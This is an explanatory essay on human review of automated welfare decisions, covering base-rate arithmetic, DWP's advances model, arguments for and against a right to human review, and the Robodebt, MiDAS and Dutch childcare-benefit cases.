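# Human review of AI assessments and automated decisions: its effect on trust and on the quality of decisions

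## What does it mean for a human to scrutinise an automated decision?

In human review of automated decisions, a person examines what software has produced about somebody and has the power to change the outcome. Benefits offices, employers, insurers, courts and hospitals use software to score people, and the score may decide or strongly influence who gets paid, hired, insured or released. The person may review every case or only a few, before the decision takes effect or months afterwards. Writers also call this practice human oversight, or keeping a human in the loop. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, stress that oversight is deliberate, meaning that an organisation assigns people to monitor a system and intervene to make harm less likely and less severe.

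A hypothetical benefits office receives 10,000 claims a month. Its software scores each one for fraud risk and flags every claim above a threshold. The claimant is the affected person, and the staff member who examines a flagged claim is the reviewer. The office is the deployer because it uses the software to decide, and the company that built the software is the provider.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a close counterpart, a model that scores requests for Universal Credit advances, which are repayable sums that support new claimants until their first benefit payment. Staff examine the requests it rates as high risk. In 2024–25 the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, according to *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), its assessment of whether the model treats claimants fairly.

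### Who decides, and by what method

The type of system the invented office has depends on what happens after the software flags a claim. If the software stops payment on every flagged claim and sends out a letter, that is an automated decision, meaning a decision about a person that is produced by software. If a flagged file goes to a caseworker, who reads it and then pays or refuses the claim, the software is decision support. Data protection law has a further category, the solely automated decision, which is taken without meaningful human involvement.

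In practice, the distinction between an automated decision and a human one is not always clear. A caseworker who has three minutes per file and refuses whatever the software flags gets the same results as a system that sends refusals automatically. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, addresses cases where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. It advises the deployer to "treat the system as if it was operating autonomously" and to build its safeguards accordingly.

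One office can also run both kinds at once. DWP says its model takes no automated decisions, because a member of staff decides on every request that the model refers. Yet in the same fairness assessment, DWP compares those requests with others that it describes as "approved automatically". So a person makes every refusal that starts with the model, but usually nobody reviews a payment. This is sensible if the worry is an honest person going without money, though it means most of the human attention goes to preventing wrongful refusals rather than wrongful payments.

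The software's method matters as well as the division of labour. Rule-based software applies conditions that somebody wrote down, such as "flag any claim where declared earnings differ from tax records by more than £100 a month". Anyone who can read the rule can challenge it. A flaw in the rule applies equally to everyone who meets its conditions, so one well-documented case may be enough to expose it.

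Developers build a learned model by giving a training procedure thousands of past claims with their outcomes. The procedure finds the combination of features that best separates fraudulent claims from the rest, so the model contains no written rule. DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes a model of this type, a classifier trained on the outcomes of past requests for advances that gives each new request a probability of fraud. Developers expect such a model to be wrong some of the time, so one wrong flag is little evidence against it, and judging it takes many cases. It can also repeat the mistakes of earlier staff, since the outcomes it was trained on include them. Benefits work uses both written rules and learned models. An article in *Counsel*, a magazine for barristers, lists data-matching systems at DWP alongside the advances model. The EDPS counts both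 methods as automated decision-making.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose 1% of the invented office's claims are fraudulent, and its software catches 90% of the fraud but wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims. Most people would call that a good system.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest claims | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All claims | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

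The 495 honest claims that the software flags are false positives, and the 10 fraudulent ones it lets through are false negatives. Of the 585 people under suspicion, 90 (15%) have committed fraud and the other 85% are innocent.

The reason is the base rate, the share of fraud among all claims. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so the small share of honest claims that the software wrongly flags is larger in number than the frauds it catches. If b is the base rate, s the share of fraud that the software catches and f the share of honest claims that it wrongly flags, the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent is sb / (sb + f(1 − b)). With the same software, two in three flagged claims would be fraudulent in an office with a base rate of 10%, but fewer than two in a hundred would be in an office with a base rate of 0.1%.

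Common summaries of performance hide all this. The invented system classifies 95% of claims correctly, but software that never flagged anybody would classify 99% correctly. Comparing the system with chance is also misleading, because a flagged claim in this office is 15 times more likely to be fraudulent than one picked at random, yet five out of six flags are wrong.

DWP reports that its model is 2.9 times more effective at finding fraudulent advance requests than a random sample. Most of the requests it flagged would be fraudulent only if more than 17% of those in the random sample were too. Outsiders cannot tell whether the share is anywhere near that high. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to Parliament, the department's most senior official conceded that DWP has no formal random enquiry programme to measure the exact proportion of fraudulent requests (Schofield, 2025).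 He did report that staff had rejected about 7,000 high-risk requests over three years.

The Guardian, in *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), reported that two-thirds of the housing benefit claims that a DWP system marked as high risk over three years were legitimate. Most of the flags were wrong even though the system was looking for error as well as fraud, a broader and presumably more common target than the one in the invented office. In the pilot, according to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), two-thirds of high-risk cases had involved a wrong award, and DWP had used that result to justify the national launch. In live use, those proportions were roughly reversed. A hit rate measured on one pool of claims at a particular time may not hold for another pool.

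A reviewer who judged all 585 flagged files correctly would clear 495 of them, disagreeing with the software about 85% of the time. If staff instead upheld 95% of the flags, a rate that might reassure a manager, at least 466 honest people would lose their money, even if every clearance was correct.

### Four points at which a person can step in

In the most familiar arrangement, a reviewer opens each flagged file, checks the evidence, and pays or refuses the claim before any decision takes effect. This is the only arrangement that can help the 495 wrongly flagged claimants before they miss a payment. It does nothing about the 10 fraudulent claims that the software passed, because nobody opens those files. Finding them would mean reading about 940 files for each fraud. The reviewer also cannot catch a mistake in the file itself, because an incorrect tax record misleads a caseworker as easily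 as the software.

A cheaper arrangement is to let the software run while a person monitors it and handles the exceptions. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that passes a case to a human when income records conflict with what the claimant declared, or when hardship is undocumented. The person monitoring should also notice gross malfunctions, such as a jump from 585 to 5,000 flags in a month. But they miss confident errors, because an honest claim with a score of 0.97 looks like any other strong case. The EDPS also calls it a flawed assumption that systems will refer unusual cases to a human, since a system may register high uncertainty and still proceed unless its builders gave it an explicit way to defer.

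When a decision is reconsidered after a complaint, the reviewer hears the claimant's own account, which the software never had. The claimant might explain, for example, that regular deposits mistaken for undeclared wages were a brother repaying a loan. The reviewer can then correct a mistake that the file alone would not reveal. But the correction comes after the harm, and only for people who know that a decision was made about them, understand it well enough to object, and have the energy to do so. This practical ability to challenge a decision and have it looked at again is called contestability. Complaints also give a lopsided picture of errors, because claimants may contest a wrongful refusal but won't report their own undetected fraud.

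In an audit, investigators assess results in aggregate. They thoroughly examine a sample of claims, including unflagged ones, and count the false positives and false negatives. DWP does a version of this with advances. It sends staff a random sample of requests that the model rated as low risk, mixed in with the high-risk ones, without showing them the score or telling them that the model made the referral. The low-risk sample helps the department find some of the model's false negatives.

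Aggregate figures can also reveal patterns that no single file contains, so a caseworker who reviews every request carefully could still miss them. DWP found that its model was 2.27 times as likely to refer non-UK nationals as UK nationals, although staff rejected referred requests from the two groups at about the same rate. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to come under suspicion as those aged 35 to 44, but the suspicion was correct only 0.58 times as often. The department decided to retrain the model.

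Audits can also miss mistakes, depending on what the auditor counts as one. Each year DWP samples benefit payments to estimate how much it pays out wrongly. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts overpayments in 2025–26 at 6.0% of spending outside the State Pension, or £9.7 billion. Fraud made up 4.2 percentage points of that, claimants' honest mistakes 1.1 and officials' mistakes 0.6. These are shares of money, so they don't give base rates for claims. In some cases where a claimant misdeclared income from another benefit, DWP attributes the mistake to the claimant even though its own records showed the income. The National Audit Office would attribute it to the department. People also received an estimated £3.7 billion less than they could have that year because of their own mistakes, but that sum appears in a separate publication, not in the fraud and error statistics.

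An audit alone also doesn't correct individual cases. The EDPS points out that sampling is retrospective and gives no remedy to a person whose claim falls outside the sample. The invented office could learn from an excellent audit that 85% of its flags are wrong and still not know which 495 people it had wrongly flagged. Gaube and colleagues therefore argue for several layers of oversight, in which some people correct individual outputs as they appear, others monitor aggregate behaviour so that the system can be redesigned or retrained, and others enforce legal and contractual duties.

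### Three claims made for review

People who want a human in the process may mean any of three things, and they often switch between them. The first is that the claimant is owed a review and a person accountable for the decision, whatever the effect on the statistics. The second is that review makes the public trust the system. The third is that review makes the decisions better.

*What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee had said the government's use of such tools was "doomed to fail" without public trust. Answering questions about whether the model was worth its cost, a DWP spokesperson said, "Real people always make the final call." That may reassure people, but it gives no information about how many of the final calls were right.

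In the invented office, review could raise trust without improving decisions. Suppose staff approve every flag without opening the file, which is rubber-stamping, and each letter carries a caseworker's name. A survey might well find claimants more confident than before, although all 495 honest people still lose their payments. Review could also improve decisions without changing trust, if staff worked carefully and cleared most of the 495 but the office never mentioned it. The claim that people are owed a review is separate, because it rests on moral and legal argument. Even if the software became so good that reviewers hardly ever changed anything, a refused claimant might still be entitled to reasons and to a person who answers for the refusal. Proving that entitlement would not show that anyone carries out the review well.

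Judging whether review improves decisions requires a standard. Suppose the reviewers clear 450 of the 495 honest claims but mistakenly clear 60 of the 90 fraudulent ones. Total errors fall from 505 to 115, but undetected fraud rises from 10 cases to 70. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to refuse an honest claimant than to pay a dishonest one. The standard also has to be independent of the review. DWP counts a referral as correct when a member of staff goes on to refuse the request, so a wrongful refusal would count as a success for the model.

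The EDPS's definitions, from a September 2025 document, rely heavily on the third claim. The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" if a person takes an active part and makes the system's decisions better, so a purely formal or symbolic check doesn't count. The person's position and powers must also allow substantive monitoring. "Effective" oversight has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes", which means that it prevents or reduces harm, promotes fairness, and makes decisions better, more reliable and more accountable. The EDPS uses these definitions only in that document and does not offer them as legal interpretation.

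Both of the EDPS's definitions depend on results. The related phrase "meaningful human involvement" means that the reviewer has the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome, and uses them. A caseworker in the invented office could fully meet that description by reading every file with care and overruling the software whenever she disagreed. But if she cleared so many fraudulent claims and refused so many honest ones that the office would have done better without her, her oversight would fail both definitions.

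## Why might people be owed a human review, and who then answers for the decision?

If the benefits office ended its caseworkers' reviews because they added errors, a refused claimant might still complain that she was entitled to a human review. According to *The right to human decision* (2026), the governments and regional bodies that have endorsed a right to have important automated decisions reviewed by a person with the final say include the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay.

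The arguments for a right to human review are based on due process, justice in the individual case, dignity, and the need for someone to answer for the decision. Some of these arguments are much stronger than others.

### Notice and a hearing

Due process is the American constitutional rule that government may not take away a person's life, liberty or property without a fair procedure. Benefits that a statute grants count as property. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron starts from what an agency owes anyone who stands to lose such benefits. The agency must give them notice of what is at issue, what evidence it holds and how it decides, and a hearing before an impartial official.

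Citron argues that automation can undermine both. Colorado's benefits system kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step, so the agency could not have given a claimant proper reasons. Programmers also change rules when they turn them into code, so a person could lose benefits under a rule that nobody with authority had adopted. Colorado's system, for example, made staff ask some food stamp applicants whether they were beggars, a question that no federal or state policy required.

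A hearing may not help much, because an official who is neutral between the parties may still presume that the computer is right, which is automation bias. Courts disqualify officials for personal or financial ties, but not for a bias towards software. An expert who could analyse the program might overcome the presumption. But when American courts decide whether to grant extra procedure, they weigh the person's interest and the likely reduction in error against the cost to the government (*Mathews v. Eldridge*, 1976), and an expert costs far more than one person's benefits.

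Citron thinks this calculation leaves out most of the benefit, because once programmers fix a flaw, every later case benefits at almost no extra cost. Suppose the hypothetical office pays an expert £30,000 in a dispute over a £300 claim. If the expert finds a flaw that causes 50 wrongful refusals of that size a month, fixing it saves claimants £15,000 a month, which matches the expert's fee after two months.

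That argument, like much of the due process case, is about accuracy. But the case also includes the claim that a person should hear the reasons and have her say before she loses something, whether or not this makes the decision more accurate. Several of the remedies Citron proposes don't involve a reviewer, such as software that records the rule it applied at every step, but others do. She wants agencies to train hearing officers about automation bias and make them explain in writing how far they relied on the computer. She also wants agencies not to automate decisions that the law leaves to discretion, such as when a statute says that an official "may" act.

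### Cases the rules did not foresee

A claimant declares her earnings three weeks late because she was in intensive care. Under a written rule about deadlines, she has missed the deadline. A learned model has no field for intensive care, so it groups her with past claimants who declared late, some of whom were hiding income. Both the rule and the model have worked as intended, but nobody has considered whether her lateness should be interpreted in the usual way.

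Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice, the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without generalising from earlier ones. If people are owed that kind of assessment, a model that generalises from earlier cases cannot provide it. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) traces this idea to Aristotle's remark that one cannot pronounce rightly in general terms about some things, human behaviour among them. German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case. A person in the loop can look at information the software doesn't take in and can reason about mitigating circumstances, although the 2019 paper claims only that she "may be able to" serve individual justice this way.

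In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Geddes (2022) makes a related objection to predictive algorithms in court. She argues that law has traditionally drawn its credibility from evaluating the individual carefully, whereas an algorithm's authority comes from patterns in a population.

### Being heard, and having someone to ask

The dignity argument is that people should be able to explain themselves to somebody who can understand them, even if the decision stays the same. Being sorted by a machine seems to deny them the standing to be heard. Ordinary people raise this kind of objection too. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments on how fair people find algorithmic decisions, in which participants complained of arbitrariness, generalisation and indignity.

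Whoever uses power over a person owes that person a justification. That means giving reasons, taking questions about them, and bearing consequences if the reasons turn out to be bad, such as an apology, a repayment or the loss of a job. Software can print a reason but can't bear these consequences, so a human being has to answer for the decision, however often the software is right.

### Huq's reply

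In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq makes the fullest case against a right to human review. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* still describes it as the most significant and systematic treatment of the question, despite dramatic changes in AI since. Huq first narrows what the right could mean. People choose the training data, the features and the threshold, so every machine decision already involves human judgment. A distinct right to a human decision must therefore mean a right to have a person step in after the software has classified somebody.

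Huq notes that judges show hindsight bias and implicit racial bias. In one study he cites, factors relevant to the case explained only about a third of asylum outcomes. Nor can anyone inspect how a caseworker reached her view, so people ask her and decide whether to believe the answer. With software, an investigator can change one input and see whether the result changes, and the deployer can choose a simpler model because it is easier to explain. Huq concludes that neither humans nor machines are reliably more transparent than the other.

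Huq's hardest case is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose story he takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Taylor, and she lost housing assistance until one conscientious person looked into it. Huq accepts that this is troubling, but people like Taylor would not be the only ones with a right of review. Wealth, education and social class help determine who appeals, and some who appeal have weak cases but persuasive stories. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who object to low grades that their children deserved. If flawed human reviewers give in to such appeals, the net error rate rises. Reversing a correct refusal of aid also harms people in need who could have received the money.

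Huq also argues that the claimant's own account will not often matter. If the law lists exactly which facts count, facts outside the list are irrelevant. If the model lacks a fact that does count, the agency should add it to the model for everybody, and correcting cases one by one may only delay that change.

Huq is also unpersuaded by the argument from individual justice. A machine can use facts about an individual, and a hurried official may rely on stereotypes. The law also constantly relies on generalisations, as when it requires everyone to wear a seat belt. He does distinguish evidence that depends on what happened from evidence that only gives the odds. Suppose a laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. A friend who walks past and sees blue has evidence that would have been different had the screen been red. The owner, who knows only the odds, would believe it was blue either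 way. A penalty based on the owner's kind of evidence won't deter anyone, because it doesn't depend on what the person did. Huq thinks this matters little in practice because most government uses of machine learning make predictions rather than establish past facts.

He argues that concern for dignity can also favor automated decisions. An official who ranks people in a few minutes may dislike them, and hears about their failings. Welfare claimants already carry a stigma, and an impersonal system might spare them some shame. He suggests that wanting a human, given the costs, may be "little more than an aesthetic preference". A claimant who hopes for mercy has no right to it, because mercy is by definition discretionary. He adds that government often acts without giving reasons, and that a model's decisions do have reasons, which its designers settled earlier.

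Huq would rather give people a right, enforceable in court, to a well-calibrated machine decision. At a minimum, the tool would have to be free of flawed training data and meet common industry performance standards. He calls the proposal tentative and leaves much of its content for later. He would also keep machines out of decisions that require an ethical judgment, or where there is too little data or no sound measure of what is being predicted.

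### What survives

Dignity is the weakest argument for a right to human review. Whether a claimant gets more respect from an official than from a website depends on the official. In a study by Binns and colleagues, thinking about the automated nature of a decision eased some of the participants' concerns about justice and raised others. Making human review optional would at least let people who dread dealing with an official avoid it. But if reviewers make extra mistakes, other people bear the consequences, so the option needs a stronger justification than preference.

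The argument from individual justice still holds, but in fewer cases. Huq's own limits rule out a machine decision where the law calls for judgment about what is reasonable or excusable, and Citron, arguing from the opposite side, draws nearly the same line. Huq's screensaver distinction matters more in a benefits office than he allows. An office that refuses a claim for fraud is accusing the claimant of having done something, but a score of 0.97 mainly reflects how people with similar files behaved. The office needs evidence that would have been different if the claimant were honest.

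The due process argument for human review largely holds. The claimant whose brother was repaying a loan wants to correct her file, not to get an exception to the rules, and a more accurate model would go just as wrong using the same file. Good calibration wouldn't protect her either. In the technical sense, a system is calibrated if, for example, about 15 in 100 of the claims it scores at 15% are fraudulent. The invented office could meet that standard exactly and still refuse 85 honest people in every 100 it flagged. Huq means something broader by calibration, but the right he proposes also applies to the system rather than to the person's case. He points out that criminal law accepts some wrongful convictions, because it convicts on proof beyond reasonable doubt. But it gives the defendant a trial first, so it is an awkward precedent for refusing a hearing.

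He concedes that individual reviews might help diagnose systemic faults. Given this and Citron's arithmetic about fixing a flaw once, appeals and better calibration seem to conflict less than he suggests. But this depends on people using their right to contest decisions, and on somebody passing the findings to the people who maintain the software.

The argument that someone must answer for the decision also holds. The designers' reasons might explain why the threshold is where it is, but they don't explain why this claimant's deposits counted as wages, and she can't question the designers anyway. But the argument supports less than advocates of review tend to want, because the person who answers could be a head of service who has never opened the file. Putting a caseworker's name on the decision helps only if the caseworker has enough control over it to answer for it.

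### Control without a hand on the switch

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for such control, which they call tracking and tracing. They were concerned partly with autonomous weapons, where a "human in the loop" might be a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on.

Tracking means that the whole system, people and machines together, responds to the relevant moral reasons of those who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts of the situation. The benefits office could test this by changing a fact that ought to matter and seeing whether the outcome changes. Tracing means that the outcome can be followed back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.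 Neither condition requires anybody to be watching when the decision is made, so a well-designed automatic system might meet both. Having a person approve every case might still fail to meet either condition.

Suppose the software gives the claimant with the loan a score of 0.97, and the caseworker's screen shows the score without a reason. The bank statements, which label the payments as loan repayments, start on page 14 of the file. A proper check takes 25 minutes, but the caseworker has three minutes per file because her quota is 20 an hour. She must write a justification and get her manager's signature to clear the claim, but she can refuse it by clicking a button under the words "I have reviewed this claim". She refuses it, and the claimant does not get her money.

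Tracking fails here because the outcome depends on the score and the time available, even though the office exists to pay people who are entitled. Page 14 could say "wages" or "loan" and the result would be the same, because nobody reads that far.

Tracing may also fail, because each person knows only part of what is going wrong. The caseworker knows that she hasn't read the file, but not why the score is high. Her manager knows the quota and can see that staff have almost stopped clearing anyone. The provider knows from its own tests that the model confuses regular family transfers with wages, but it doesn't know about the quota. The head of the office, who approved both the contract and the staffing, could have put these facts together. If she never asked, nobody in the chain understands the system they are running.

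How much blame each party deserves depends on the details. The caseworker made a false statement, though a small one under pressure. She deserves less blame if she had already protested about the quota, and much more if the word "loan" was at the top of page 1. The manager is to blame for making the review a formality, unless the quota came from above and she had no power to change it. A provider that kept quiet about a known weakness shares responsibility for every refusal the weakness causes. If it gave a clear warning and the office ignored it, most of its share passes to the office, as the deployer.

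The deployer owes the claimant her money and an answer in every version of the case. Checking 585 flagged files properly takes about 244 hours a month, but the quota provides 29, and whoever approved the budget could have calculated that shortfall. This is a judgment about moral responsibility, and a court might divide liability differently.

### Who gets the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure in a system over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that a human operator can absorb moral and legal responsibility in a way that protects the technology, and the organisations behind it, from scrutiny. One of its cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where attention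 focused on the operators even though the control room had given them misleading information about a stuck valve. This can happen without anyone planning it, simply because the operator was the last person to touch the controls.

The caseworker's click has the same effect. Kaczmarczyk (2026) warns in *Iluzja kontroli* ("The illusion of control") that a human who merely authorises a system's outputs may only legitimise them and hide the lack of real control. Even Citron's sensible rule that officials should explain their reliance on the computer could backfire under a quota, because the office would collect 20 hurried explanations an hour, each in a junior employee's name.

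Experiments give Elish some support. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge crashes in cars where a human and a machine shared control. When only one had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

How harshly people judge a professional depends largely on whether the professional followed the AI's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), a representative sample of 2,000 American adults each read one of four stories in which an AI system recommended a treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected it, and the patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice less harshly than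 doctors who rejected it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care had no comparable advantage over those who accepted it.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 people to act as jurors. Each read about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed abnormality, either a brain bleed or a cancer. The researchers varied whether an AI had also examined the scan and what it had found.

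| Share siding with the patient | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI used | 56% | 65% |
| AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every row. An AI that also missed the abnormality gave the radiologist little protection, and the small differences from the first row could be chance. Participants judged the radiologist much more harshly for overruling an AI that was right. They judged individually from short descriptions, without deliberating as a jury would, and they knew from the start that the abnormality was there.

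If benefits staff expect the same treatment, they take a personal risk when they clear a claim with a score of 0.97. If the claim proves fraudulent, the caseworker will be on record as having overruled the software. Wrongly refusing a claim is less risky for her, because the software made the same mistake and the claimant may never complain. Bernstein and colleagues found that when they also told participants how often the AI's positive findings were false alarms, the share siding with the patient fell from 73% to 49% in the brain bleed case, though it fell much less in the cancer case. To help its caseworkers in the same way, the invented office could print on every file that 85 of every 100 flags are wrong.

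## What has happened where human review was missing or empty?

The caseworker with the three-minute quota is invented, but inquiries, audits and journalists have documented real offices like hers. In some, nobody looked at a case before the decision took effect. In others, someone did, but lacked the information, time or authority to correct a mistake.

These cases came to light because they went badly wrong, so they can't show how often review fails or how many errors reviewers catch. They also can't show how much a proper review would have helped, because that would require a comparison with similar decisions that were properly reviewed. Only the Michigan case comes close to offering one.

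### No reviewer

For years, Australia's Department of Human Services compared the earnings that benefit recipients declared with the earnings that employers reported to the tax office. Compliance officers investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year by hand, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. In 2015 the department began to replace these checks with a calculation, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt.

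The calculation, income averaging, took a person's earnings from tax records and spread them evenly across the year. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work, claims a benefit for the other half and truthfully declares no earnings. Averaging gives her earnings of A$500 in every fortnight, so she appears not to have declared A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the calculation gives her a debt of A$3,250, although she was paid correctly. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings. A researcher who examined the method for the official inquiry pointed out in Austaxpolicy that students were particularly likely to be misjudged, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

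A compliance officer with the student's payslips would have seen that she earned nothing in those months, but Robodebt did not require an officer to check them. Recipients who did not respond faced debt collectors, and the government could take their tax refunds.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the Robodebt scheme in July 2023. Income averaging was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on calculating income, according to a summary of the commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts more than 500,000 victims. The commission also heard from mothers whose children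 had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

Averaging is a written rule, and a single well-documented case can expose the error in such a rule. Critics exposed it early. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, dates the heavy public criticism to the end of 2016. The government still kept the scheme going for about three more years, until November 2019, and the Federal Court found it unlawful late that year.

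From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system instead of people to identify fraud and set penalties. The system was called MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. Northern Express describes a claimant whose part-time job paid her every two weeks. She halved each payment and reported the result as her weekly income, but her employer reported what she had earned each week. The figures didn't match, and MiDAS classified the mismatch as fraud. The state took her income tax refund.

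Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that MiDAS also often accused people without all the information it needed, and that records obtained by the Detroit Free Press point to a fault in importing data as the cause. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state fund that received the penalties grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016.

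Claimants and their lawyers complained in the press in 2015, and the agency stopped issuing automated fraud findings that August. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that in April 2016 the state's Auditor General found that the agency needed to explain better to people why it was accusing them. Congressman Sander Levin pressed the state to re-examine the old findings, and the agency eventually reviewed 62,784 that nobody had appealed. The software had decided some of these alone and had passed others to an investigator. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

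| Who made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The state reversed findings about half as often when an investigator had been involved. This is the best evidence in any of these cases that a human made a difference, but it is much weaker than evidence from an experiment. Nobody assigned cases to investigators at random, and the ones that MiDAS passed on may have been easier or harder than the rest. The table also includes only people whom the agency penalised. If investigators cleared some claimants, the 44% leaves out those successes. The true benefit could therefore be larger or smaller than the difference in reversal rates suggests.

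The agency says that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't due but hadn't intended fraud. Wrongly accusing them of fraud was still a serious error. The more famous figure of 93% comes from an earlier, partial review and is based on 22,427 of about 53,600 cases, according to the Associated Press (2017).

*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers the agency's review of fraud findings made with some staff involvement, when about half the cases had been reviewed. The agency had reversed 6,872 findings by then. In 72% of them, it had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter and used the result as evidence that she had worked in weeks when she claimed benefits. This is nearly the same mistake as Robodebt's, but here staff were involved. An investigator who follows the same rule as the software adds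 very little protection against a flaw in that rule.

In another 15% of those reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, so contact alone might have prevented them. But some of the people whose cases were reversed may have been guilty. The US Department of Labor had disallowed quarterly averaging, so the agency dropped cases that relied on it unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which the agency often had trouble getting.

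Applying the percentages to the table gives about 44,000 reversed findings. The number of people is less certain because one person could have several cases. The state's final review covered 49,910 people, and the University of Michigan (2024) estimates that about 40,000 were wrongly accused. Remedies were slow. The agency announced more than $20.8 million in refunds in 2017, and a $20 million legal settlement came nearly nine years after the events.

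### A reviewer without the facts

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch benefits service used a machine-learning model to choose which draft decisions about childcare and rent benefits staff would review before payment. Every month, the model scored each draft from 0 to 1 for the risk that it contained an error. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of drafts scored below 0.2. Staff reviewed as many of the highest-scoring drafts as they had capacity for.

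The government told parliament in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) that these staff knew neither the score nor the reason for the selection. They compared the application with the legal requirements and asked the applicant for documents if something looked incorrect. The service could wrongly cut the benefit if the documents didn't arrive or if it failed to record them properly. Parents who asked what was wrong with their application often got no answer, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

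DWP also hides the score from its staff, but it mixes in some low-risk requests, so staff can infer less about a person from receiving their file. A Dutch reviewer could presumably guess that a file had reached her because something looked suspicious, without knowing what to check or what to discount.

The reviewer didn't know why applicants had been selected for review, so she couldn't see that lacking Dutch citizenship had raised their scores, or notice the pattern across cases. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

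Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of the nearly 93,000 applications that the model selected, which would be an impressive hit rate in most fraud work. But the service applied the rules so strictly that a small mistake could cost a family a large sum. Amnesty International gives the examples of a missing signature on a childcare contract and a late payment of the parent's own contribution. The service also used its staff's decisions as new examples of correct and incorrect applications when it updated the model. Any undue harshness in those decisions therefore affected which applications the model selected, and the hit rate would have looked good whether or not the decisions were too harsh.

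It is unclear how much of the harm came from the model. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (Dienst Toeslagen, 2024) compared 1,200 applications that the benefits service's model had selected with 1,200 that had reached staff in other ways, such as through a rule that picked out large childcare claims. It found no sign that staff had treated the model's selections more harshly. When childcare applicants had not fully answered a request for information, the law required a reminder before the service could stop a benefit. Staff sent one in 71 of 221 cases from the model and only 14 of 197 from the comparison group.

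The comparison is limited because the service's own employees reviewed the files, although two outside professors checked the design and results. The comparison group for rent benefits also turned out to be unsuitable, and nobody judged whether the decisions were right. But the comparison is consistent with another figure in the same study. Of more than 80,000 people the model selected, the compensation body had recognised about 5,500 as victims of the wider affair, in which Amnesty International says the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud. The model affected who was scrutinised, and it selected many people who were single, poor or not Dutch, but much of the damage came from what staff did to any file that reached them.

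The damage included sudden demands for large repayments, evictions and broken marriages. A tip in April 2017 led the data protection authority to investigate the use of nationality, and the affair became a public scandal in 2018. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

### A reviewer without time

Faced with a backlog, the Dutch service also spent twelve days in February 2016 marking every childcare debt above €3,000 a year as the result of intent or gross negligence, without any further check. Its only purpose was to reduce its workload. People with this label could lose the chance to repay in instalments.

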